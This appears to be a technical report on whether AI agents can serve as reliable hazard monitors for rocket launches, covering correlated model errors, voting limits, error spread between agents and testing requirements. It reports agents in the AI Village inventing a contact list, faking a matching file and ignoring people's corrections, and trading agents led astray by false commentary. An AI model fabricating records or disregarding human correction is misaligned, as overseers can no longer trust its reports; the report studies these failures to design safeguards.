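Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models and measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

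More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the 71-model leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would share about 74% of their wrong answers. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added seven points and a shared base design added eight, while the same difference in accuracy added five.

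Shared mistakes can mislead a model that grades other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. That model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. An AI agent that reviews another agent's diagnosis could approve a wrong diagnosis for the same reason.

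The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It cannot go directly into a calculation about alarms, because two monitors that report only "hazard" or "no hazard" always agree when both are wrong. For that calculation, engineers need to know how often both monitors are wrong on the same case, which the 60% figure does not measure.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

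Even if engineers know how often every pair of monitors fails together, they can't work out how often the whole group does. Suppose three monitors face the same 1,000 leaks. Each misses 10, and any two of them have 4 missed leaks in common. Both columns below fit this description.

| Among 1,000 leaks | Misses shared by all three | Misses shared only in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by exactly one monitor | 18 | 6 |
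| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 12 |
| Missed by all three | 4 | 0 |
| Leaks missed if any one report stops the countdown | 4 | 0 |
| Leaks missed by a two-out-of-three vote | 4 | 12 |

Each monitor's miss rate and each pair's correlation are the same in both columns. But the any-one rule misses four leaks when all three monitors share their misses, and none when only pairs do. The two-out-of-three vote does worse in the second case, because any two monitors that miss the same leak can outvote the third. Engineers have to count joint misses directly to choose between the rules.

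Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often 67 language models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that reproduces how often each pair of models errs together, and assumes that errors otherwise follow a bell-curve pattern, predicted 2.3%. The difference probably arises because all the models fail together on a small share of problems, which pairwise correlations can't capture.

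The gap between the predicted and real rates grows with the size of the group. A simpler version of the prediction is exact for two models, but for all 67 the real rate is about 2.5 times the predicted one. This error would therefore probably affect a vote among three monitors less than it would affect a large pool, though the leak example shows that it can still affect the smaller vote.

### A ceiling on votes and routers

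The co-failure rate also limits how accurate any combination of models can be. If every model answers a question wrongly, a majority vote returns a wrong answer. So does a router, which picks one model for each question, and a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and passes doubtful questions to a stronger one. The accuracy of any such system is therefore at most one minus the co-failure rate.

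On Chen's mathematics set, this ceiling is 94.8% and the best single model scored 83.6%, so choosing perfectly among the models would gain about 11 percentage points. Real systems may gain much less, because they don't know in advance which model is right. On an easier set of questions with 15 models, Chen trained or prompted four routers to choose among the models. The best router captured only about 9% of the possible gain, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

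The same logic sets a minimum miss rate for alarms. If any one monitor can trigger the alarm, the system misses a hazard only when every monitor misses it, so its miss rate equals the co-failure rate on real hazards. A rule that requires more votes will miss at least as many. These limits do not apply to a system that can produce an answer none of its members gave. For example, a launch team can stop the countdown because of something it sees for itself, even if no monitor raises an alarm.

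A low co-failure rate does not by itself show that a group of monitors is good. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen asked 79 questions from the same set without answer options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With dozens of models and a few options, some model will often be right by luck, but nobody knows which one. Similarly, if enough monitors raised alarms at random, at least one would nearly always be sounding, during safe countdowns as well as real leaks.

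The 5.2% is based on 17 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The pairwise prediction of 2.3% corresponds to about eight questions, so the excess is about nine. A few faulty answer keys could account for part of this excess. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed in a set of more than 12,000, and in at least one case the models agreed because the test was flawed. Chen also found joint failures on a second mathematics set, where all models missed 13 of 298 problems, and in programming, where 18 models all failed 5 of 63. These counts are also small, but they make it less likely that the result comes from one bad test.

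### Three models reading chemical hazards

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested an actual vote among three models in a safety-related task. The models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for a substance, such as a warning that it is flammable. The vote kept each statement that a majority of the models reported. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the statements on the official record.

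Each model read each of the nine substances ten times. Tunctürk and colleagues excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors.

| System | Failures, one hazard statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
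| Vote of all three | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The overall rates assume that 80% of real requests would concern substances with several statements. The ranges show how the estimates change with the starting assumptions, but don't include the uncertainty from testing so few substances.

The vote did much better than the weakest model and better than the middle one, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini, which made no errors. It corrected 36 of the 37 answers on which a single model failed. The vote's only failure came after the connection to Gemini was lost. The vote then kept a statement only if both remaining models reported it, and Qwen omitted one. The rule for handling a missing vote therefore caused the failure, even though GPT-5-mini had the right answer.

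Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated the effect of a voter that makes mistakes. If the voter fails on 0.1% of requests, they estimate that the whole system fails on 3.6% to 6.2%. This estimate is higher than the one from the actual votes because it combines the models' separate failure rates as if their errors were independent. If the voter fails on 5% of requests, the system fails on 8.3% to 10.8%, about as often as Gemini alone. If the voter fails on 10%, the system fails on 13.1% to 15.5%, so Gemini alone would fail less often.

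Nine substances are too few to show whether the models fail independently. If their errors were independent, Gemini and Qwen would be expected to fail together in about three runs, based on their separate failure rates, but they never did. However, all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and all 30 of Qwen's came from three others. Gemini's difficult substance could have been any of seven, so there was a 3 in 7 chance that it would be one of Qwen's. The vote would then have failed in about seven more runs, even though GPT-5-mini answered correctly. Repeating the same questions ten times shows how consistent a model is, but it does not provide ten independent tests.

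### What carries over to sensor monitoring

None of these three studies tested sensor monitoring. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and résumés, Chen used mathematics, science and programming problems, and Tunctürk and colleagues used web pages, so their percentages can't serve as miss rates or beta factors for monitors on a rocket. The studies also don't separate shared misses from shared false alarms, a distinction a launch team would need.

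The logical results also apply to sensor data. No vote can detect a hazard that every monitor misses, pairwise correlations do not determine how often that happens, and an unreliable voter limits the reliability of the whole system. It is also reasonable to expect language models to share errors on sensor data, since they share errors on very different kinds of task and some faults escape every detector. Shared errors could be more common on sensor data than on exam questions, because several monitors may receive the same faulty reading, or less common if the models process the data in different ways. Engineers can find out only by running the proposed monitors on the same realistic faults and counting the cases that all of them miss.

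### Different providers

Buying models from different companies is an easy way to add diversity, but it seems to reduce the correlation between their errors only modestly. On Chen's mixed question set, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in simulated stock trading. They compared the models' trading after removing the part explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. But with only seven models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

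Different models still tend to do better than copies of one model. Chen compared repeated answers from the single best model with answers from several models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models. When each group gave three answers, the different models were about 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average.

Similar accuracy among the models matters because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one that is right. Chen tried all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models of varying quality. On average, a trio's majority vote was less accurate than its best model, by 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 on easier ones.

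### Different inputs

Using models from different providers offers little protection if they all receive the same wrong information. Ross and colleagues showed this by giving trading agents market commentary with a false claim that the displayed value of a share was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to use a lower value. Every trade by the agents moved the price toward its true value when the commentary was ordinary, but only 42% to 68% did when it was false, depending on the model. In markets made up entirely of these agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders.

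The agents were partly following instructions, so the experiment overstates how easily a bad sensor reading would mislead a monitor. Each market used only one kind of model, but all three models tested, which came from two companies, did badly when their shared input was wrong. Separate measurements could help expose such an error, but none of these studies measured how much using them reduces joint failures between AI monitors.

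### Pairing a model with a simple limit

Few monitors differ more from a language model than a fixed physical limit, which can't misread a manual and responds the same way every time. A limit on how long a reading may stay exactly constant would catch many frozen sensors, including the single frozen sensor that the specialized detector missed in Liu and colleagues' test. The model, in turn, can look for unusual patterns that stay within every limit.

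The benefit depends on whether the two miss different hazards. Suppose a learned detector misses 38% of events, as Alcarria and colleagues' did on Mission 2, and a set of limits misses half. If their misses are independent, 19% of events get past both. If the limits catch only events the detector also catches, they add nothing, and 38% still get past both. If the limits catch everything the detector misses, no event gets past both. The separate miss rates are consistent with all three outcomes, so engineers again have to count the events that both miss.

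When any one monitor can raise an alarm, adding a second monitor also adds false alarms. In *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, Allegrini and Pompei (2026) combined detectors that covered short and long stretches of Mission 1 data, flagging an event if any one of them did. On the larger part of the hidden test data, 10 of their 12 combinations scored worse than the best detector they contained. One pair scored 61 out of 100, while the better of its two detectors scored 89 alone. The best combination scored 90. The scoring gave precision more weight than misses, so a team most concerned about misses might rate some of these combinations higher.

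A physical limit causes few false alarms if engineers set it wide enough that normal operation almost never crosses it. It will then catch only severe faults, but those are often the ones a monitor must not miss. The limit should also be able to raise the alarm or stop the machine by itself, because if an AI agent has to approve the alarm first, the agent can mistakenly block a correct warning.

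## How an error passes from one AI agent to the next

AI agents that watch a machine may work in sequence, with one reading the data, another summarising it and a third recommending what to do. A later agent can give bad advice even if its own reasoning is sound, because it starts from what earlier agents wrote, which may be wrong.

### From a drifting sensor to a wrong recommendation

Suppose the pressure in a propellant tank should stay near 40 pounds per square inch during a countdown, with an upper limit of 50. Over an hour, the reading climbs steadily from 40 to 47. Either the sensor is drifting or the pressure is rising, and an engineer would want to know which.

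The first agent compares the latest reading with the limit and writes "tank pressure within limits". This is true, but it leaves out that the pressure is rising. The second agent condenses reports on thirty systems into one page and shortens this one to "propellant system normal". The third agent finds no problem on the page and recommends going ahead with the launch.

The wording grew more reassuring at each step, although no agent had new evidence. "Within limits," which described one number, became "normal," which described a whole system. A fourth agent that checked the recommendation against the summary would find them consistent, because the climb is missing from both.

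Lusser's law would give the wrong error rate for this chain, because the later errors are not independent of the first. If the climb is missing from the first report, the other two agents will almost certainly miss it too.

Words can also change meaning between agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives an invented example about a power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand then causes a worse blackout.

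### Why later agents accept a mistake

A person may question an odd figure from a colleague, but an agent typically treats it as a valid starting point for its own work, according to Reid and colleagues (2025). In another of their invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks. The first mistake is hard to anticipate because language models have uneven abilities, and an agent that forecasts demand well may still misread a simple chart.

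Training also makes language models agreeable, which sometimes makes them less accurate. When several agents repeat a claim, the next agent is more likely to agree with it, even if none of the earlier agents had good grounds for it.

The Gradient Institute's account is a risk analysis, not an experiment, but some measurements support it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) finds that in a single handoff between agents, the receiver's answer shifts toward the sender's specific wrong answer, even when the receiver has enough evidence to correct it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites Barrak's study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

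Mistakes last longer when agents store them in a shared place. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together online. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents ran on models from different companies, so mixing providers did not prevent the error from spreading.

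### Does coordination multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures do not mean that groups of agents fail 17 or 4 times as often as one agent.

The current version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks are web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and work at a computer's command line. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave every arrangement the same total budget of text for reasoning and compared five:

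- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system combines their results.
- Decentralised agents debate with one another and settle on an answer.
- In a centralised group, a coordinating agent assigns work to the others and checks what they return.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, and its other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

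The first version defined error amplification as a group's failure probability divided by a single agent's. A value of 17.2 is impossible under that definition, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a group that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often. The current version separates this task-level ratio from a trace-level factor, which comes from analysing the text in the agents' working logs. Both 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. The table lists them alongside the task-level ratios calculated from the average success rates.

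| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and centrally coordinated agents failed about as often as a single agent. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, the trace-level factor by itself had no statistically significant relationship with success. The independent agents never saw each other's work, so their factor of 17.2 can't describe an error passing from one agent to another. Their mistakes went into the combined result without any agent checking them.

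The planning task is closer to a chain, because each action changes the materials available for the next. A single agent completed 56.8% of these tasks, a centralised group 28.2% and independent agents 17.0%. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the fixed text budget, since agents that use text for messages have less left for reasoning. Inherited mistakes may therefore not be the main cause.

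The study's figures on factual errors are more useful for judging whether checks work. Compared with a single agent, these errors were 22.7% less common on average in the three arrangements where agents checked one another, and 4.6% more common among independent agents. Checking therefore removed some errors but left most of them, and the average success rate hardly changed. The models in the study's first version are all more than a year old, so newer ones may give different results.

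### When an error grows and when it dies out

Agents often exchange messages over many rounds, which gives a mistake more chances to spread but also more chances to disappear. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let $x_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on a particular mistake in round $t$. Let $g$ be the probability that one message containing the mistake leads its reader to adopt it, and $r$ the probability that an agent drops the mistake during a round. Then

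$$x_i(t+1) = (1-r)\,x_i(t) + \big(1-x_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j \big(1-g\,x_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

where the product covers every agent $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads. The first term covers an agent that already relied on the mistake and has not dropped it. The second covers an agent that did not rely on it and picks it up from at least one message.

While few agents rely on the mistake, the formula becomes much simpler. If every agent reads $d$ others, the expected number of agents that rely on the mistake changes each round by a factor of about

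$$1 - r + gd$$

The mistake spreads if $gd$ is greater than $r$, meaning that agents pick it up faster than they drop it. When some agents read more messages than others, $d$ is replaced by the spectral radius of the network, a number calculated from which agents read which others.

Suppose three agents all read each other's messages, so each reads two others ($d = 2$). Each message passes on the mistake with probability 0.2, and an agent drops it with probability $r = 0.3$ per round. The factor is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1, so if each agent starts with a 1% probability of holding the mistake, that probability rises to about 2.6% after ten rounds. If each agent reads only one other, the factor is 0.9 and the probability falls to about 0.35%. Raising $r$ to 0.5 through better checking also gives a factor of 0.9, even if each agent still reads two others.

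In a chain where messages travel only forward, the spectral radius is zero, so the condition for growth is never met. A mistake can still reach the end of the chain. If each handoff passes it on with probability 0.9, it survives two handoffs 81% of the time. The condition for growth matters when messages loop back, such as when the third agent writes "no problems found" in a log that the first agent reads before labelling the next batch of data.

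Xie and colleagues estimated $g$ and $r$ by giving one of five agents a random code word and recording how it spread. When all five agents read each other, $g$ was 0.37 and $r$ was 0.025. Each agent read four others, so $gd$ was 1.48, far more than growth requires. In a one-way chain, $g$ was 0.92. Because the code word had no meaning, these values measure how readily agents copy text, not how readily they accept a false claim. Xie and colleagues regard the growth condition as a rough guide for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

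The model also uses the same $g$ for every agent, although a summarising agent may repeat a mistake that a recommending agent would question. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring separately how each agent responds to wrong input, then combining the results along the network. If the summariser repeats 90% of wrong labels and the recommender acts on half of those it receives, 45% of wrong labels affect the recommendation. Engineers could use these measurements to find where a check would help most.

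### A false notice in six agent systems

Xie and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They placed it in the first agent's instructions in six widely used systems, each with three or four agents. In five systems, every agent came to rely on the notice. In the sixth, a one-way chain, an average of 89% did. Some systems included a reviewing agent, but it did not reliably stop the error.

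In two systems with a central coordinator, a mistake that began with the coordinator reached all the agents. When a mistake began with another agent, the infection rate was 16% in one system and 10% in the other, because the mistake could spread further only if the coordinator adopted it.

These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which models learn to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final product, although in one setting it did so in 47% of runs. A label such as "within limits" falls between an instruction and an ordinary message, because the next agent has been told to use it and has little reason to doubt it.

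In the same experiment, agents had done one round of work based on the mistake when it was corrected at step 2, and nearly four when it was corrected at step 6. A later correction therefore leaves more work to redo. The measure counts only what happened before the correction, so it does not show whether agents also become more resistant to correction.

### Checking early and keeping the readings

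A check at the end of a chain of agents may come too late. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies false statements in chains of agents that research, analyse, write and review. Without a check, 60.7% of the false statements survived to the end, and checking the final output reduced this only to 58.4%, because the agents' rewriting had removed the information needed to test the original claims. The share of errors that escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last, so a check is most useful near the start.

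Passing the original readings along with each summary keeps that information available. In the tank example, the third agent would receive the last hour of pressures as well as the word "normal", and could notice the climb. But agents sometimes follow an earlier agent's wrong answer even when they have the evidence against it, so it is safer for the third agent to assess the readings before it sees the summary. Reid and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that when agents vote, the other agents' answers be hidden from each agent until it has given its own.

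They also recommend replacing free prose with fixed fields at each handoff. For a pressure reading, the fields could give the value, the limit, the change over the past hour, the time and the sensor. An ordinary program can then check the numbers without interpreting language, and could flag a rise of 7 pounds per square inch in an hour or a sales forecast ten times the usual figure. Another field could record whether a statement came from a measurement or from another agent, which would have distinguished the empty file in the AI Village from a real contact list.

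### Checking against an outside reference

Agents that check only each other's messages can all agree on something false. An outside reference, such as a separate measurement, can expose the mistake if it doesn't share the same fault. For the tank, an engineer could check the pressure reading against a second sensor of a different type or against the positions of the vent valves. On Shuttle flight 51-F, a valve position and the discharge pressures provided this check.

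Xie and colleagues built a system that applies such checks to every message. It splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends back those that contradict it for rewriting. Depending on the mode, it either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base using a language model.

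The system was tested with deliberately inserted false messages. The fastest mode kept the false claim out of the final product in 89% of runs and the strictest mode in 94%, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own work. The strictest mode used about four and a half times as much text as self-review for each safely completed task and took 218 seconds instead of 92. That delay could fit within a long countdown, but it is too long for an engine that must shut down within a fraction of a second.

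A warning attached to a message does little if the message still goes through. In a separate test, the system succeeded in only 3% of runs when it could detect false claims but not block them, about the same as with no protection.

The method is less suited to the drifting sensor. "Tank pressure within limits" is true and contradicts nothing on record, so the system would probably let the report through. To catch the problem, the system would need a rule about what a report must include, such as the recent trend. The results also depend on the knowledge base, which Xie and colleagues built themselves. If an operator's reference data came from the drifting sensor, the check would confirm the mistake.

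### A coordinator that checks the others

Another way to contain mistakes is to route every report through a coordinating agent, which compares it with the readings before passing it on. This check is probably why errors that began outside the coordinator spread so little in the two centralised systems.

But every report now depends on the coordinator, which makes it a single point of failure. Like an unreliable voter, it limits the reliability of the whole group, because improving the other agents doesn't reduce the coordinator's own mistakes.

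Using a stronger model as coordinator may not be the best remedy. In web research tasks, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that centralised groups did better with strong models in the other roles than with a strong model as coordinator. But those tests measured average success. A safety team would care more about rare mistakes that reach every agent, so it would need to test the coordinator separately with reports that contain known errors.

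An alarm on how fast the tank pressure changes should go to the launch team without passing through the coordinator, as should the alarm for any simple limit paired with an AI agent.

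## How much testing it takes to show that monitors are reliable

Before relying on a set of monitors, a launch team needs evidence of how rarely they fail. The most direct evidence is a long run of test hazards with no misses. The lower the failure rate the team needs to show, the longer that run has to be.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a monitor fails with probability $p$ on each demand, which is an occasion when it should act. If demands are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. A clean run is unlikely if $p$ is large, so it counts as evidence that $p$ is small. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

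$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives $np \approx 3.0$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ demands without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that a monitor's failure probability is at most about $3/n$. Showing that it is at most 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free demands. If the monitor fails once during the test, it takes about 4,700 demands in total.

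A monitor that only just meets the claim, missing exactly 1 hazard in 1,000, has only a 5% chance of passing the test by catching 3,000 in a row. To have a 90% chance of passing, a monitor would have to miss no more than about 1 in 28,000.

The table applies the rule to the leak monitors, assuming as before that one countdown in 1,000 has a leak.

| Claim | Leaks needed, none missed | Countdowns needed to meet that many real leaks |
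|---|---|---|
| One monitor misses at most 1% | 300 | 300,000 |
| Two out of three, independent errors: at most 0.03% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Any one of three, independent errors: at most 0.0001% | 3 million | 3 billion |

Real launches can't supply these numbers. A hundred countdowns would probably include no leak at all, so we would learn almost nothing from them about misses. They are more useful for measuring false alarms, since almost every countdown could produce one. A hundred safe countdowns without a false alarm support a false-alarm rate of at most 3%.

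### Joint failures take longer to find

Testing two monitors on 300 leaks can support a 1% miss rate for each, but it can't show that they fail independently. If each misses 1% of leaks and their errors are independent, both will miss one leak in 10,000. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause and the rest are independent, both will miss about 0.11% of leaks, which is eleven times as many. A test with 300 leaks would still have a 72% chance of including none that both monitors miss. This is why Knight and Leveson needed a million test cases, and why Chen's count of problems that every language model got wrong was too small for a precise estimate.

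Butler and Finelli (1993) give a more extreme example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose that separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. The team might then wrongly conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

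Redundancy doesn't remove the need for long tests. A two-out-of-three vote fails at least as often as any one pair of its members fails together, so each pair's joint failure rate must be no higher than the rate claimed for the whole system. Unless engineers assume that the monitors fail independently, they have to measure those joint failures directly, which takes about as much testing as measuring the system itself.

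### Why testing cannot reach the rates asked of critical software

The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

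Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculate how long it would take to test a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. With one copy being tested, the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

Developers could instead repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data that Butler and Finelli use, the chance of one program failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% as developers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach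 and improves the program less. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. They calculate the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

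A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To show that it has an even chance of lasting a billion hours, testers would have to run it for a billion hours without a failure.

Other evidence helps less than engineers might hope. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh won't succeed. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but it can't show that the description is accurate about the real world. Littlewood and Strigini think that combining this evidence supports only slightly stronger claims, and they recommend designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software.

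These arguments are strongest for software that runs continuously, such as a flight control program that handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. A monitor that makes one decision per countdown is closer to the one-input-a-day system, if its tests are realistic and someone knows the right answer to each.

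### Tests have to match real use

The 3/n rule also requires the test demands to follow the system's operational profile. Suppose a monitor catches 3,000 test leaks in a row, but 2% of real leaks are of a kind missing from the test. The test supports a miss rate of at most 0.1% on the other 98%, but the monitor might miss every leak of the untested kind. Its overall miss rate could therefore be as high as 2.1%.

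Engineers can fix this by testing the unusual kind separately. If the monitor also catches 300 leaks of that kind in a row, the limit on its overall miss rate falls to about 0.12%. Confidence in this limit is at least 90% instead of 95%, because either of the two estimates could be wrong.

This works only for situations someone has thought of. The National Academies committee describes the same difficulty with novelty detectors, which are meant to recognize when a learned model faces something unlike its training data. Engineers test these detectors on known novelties and can't check before deployment whether future ones will be similar. Mathematical proof can't yet replace testing, because the available methods don't scale to large neural networks.

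### A new model, prompt or sensor

A test result applies to one program in one environment. Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to carry a reliability estimate from one environment to another. They also warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, so a repaired program needs a long failure-free run of its own.

The same is true when a team replaces an AI agent's language model, rewords its prompt or gives it data from a new sensor. If someone changes a fixed limit from 50 to 55, an engineer can work out exactly which readings will give a different result, but changing one sentence in a prompt might affect the agent's answers to cases that seem unrelated. The old results still give some reason for optimism, but 3,000 clean demands on the old version don't count as 3,000 on the new one. If the model's supplier can update it without notice, the team may not know which version its test results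 apply to.

A team can save its test cases and rerun them after each change, but it should not use the same cases to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which misses 1 leak in 1,000, and tests each on 3,000 leaks. Each prompt has a 5% chance of catching them all. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one prompt will do so by luck. To guard against this, the team needs a final set of cases that it has not used for tuning.

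### Pairing a complex monitor with a simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a way to support stronger claims with a feasible amount of testing. It considers two protection channels, either of which can put a machine into a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail to act when needed.

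One example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup system was hard-wired and did much less, so engineers could plausibly argue that it had no design faults.

The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
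3. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design. If the probabilities are known, A's failure on one particular demand gives no information about whether B has a fault.
4. The system's probability of failure is therefore at most $p_A \times p_B$, where $p_A$ is the probability that A fails on a demand and $p_B$ is the probability that B is imperfect.

The third step would not work for two channels that both fail occasionally, because hard demands would make their failures coincide.

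In practice, nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and one mistake, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, could undermine both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ that a shared fault defeats the whole system:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

The suggested values are 1 in 100,000 for $C$, 1 in 1,000 for $p_A$ and 1 in 100 for $p_B$, which give a result of about 2 in 100,000. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 150,000 failure-free demands, while showing the 1 in 1,000 figure for A takes only about 3,000.

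The rest of the evidence comes from analysis of B, and the 1 in 100 is an expert judgment, not a measurement. B has to be simple enough for a thorough review, preferably with a computer-checked proof. If B fails a single test, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace it. The shared term $C$ also limits how far better channels can reduce the total. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are both 1 in 10,000, their product is 1 in 100 million, but $C$ keeps the total near 1 in 100,000.

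Assessors' doubts about the two channels may also be connected in ways that $C$ doesn't capture. Littlewood and Rushby mention a method that allows for this. Someone who is 95% confident in the figure for A and 90% confident in the figure for B can be at least 85% confident in the product of the two figures. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*.

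For a rocket, A could be an AI agent and B a fixed pressure limit. The limit must be able to take effect without the agent's approval, as a 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 shows. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed.

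The limit must also be set on something that reliably indicates a fault. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor rejected correct data even though it worked as designed.

The calculation covers only hazards that B is meant to catch. A wide pressure limit may be perfect for detecting a tank about to burst but useless for detecting a slow leak. For the leak, the team would have only the agent's own test results.

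### Simulated hazards and injected faults

Since real hazards are rare, engineers can create artificial ones to test the monitors. They can simulate a leak or inject a fault into recorded data, for instance by freezing a sensor's reading or corrupting a message. If they feed the same faults to every monitor, they can also directly count the faults that monitors miss together.

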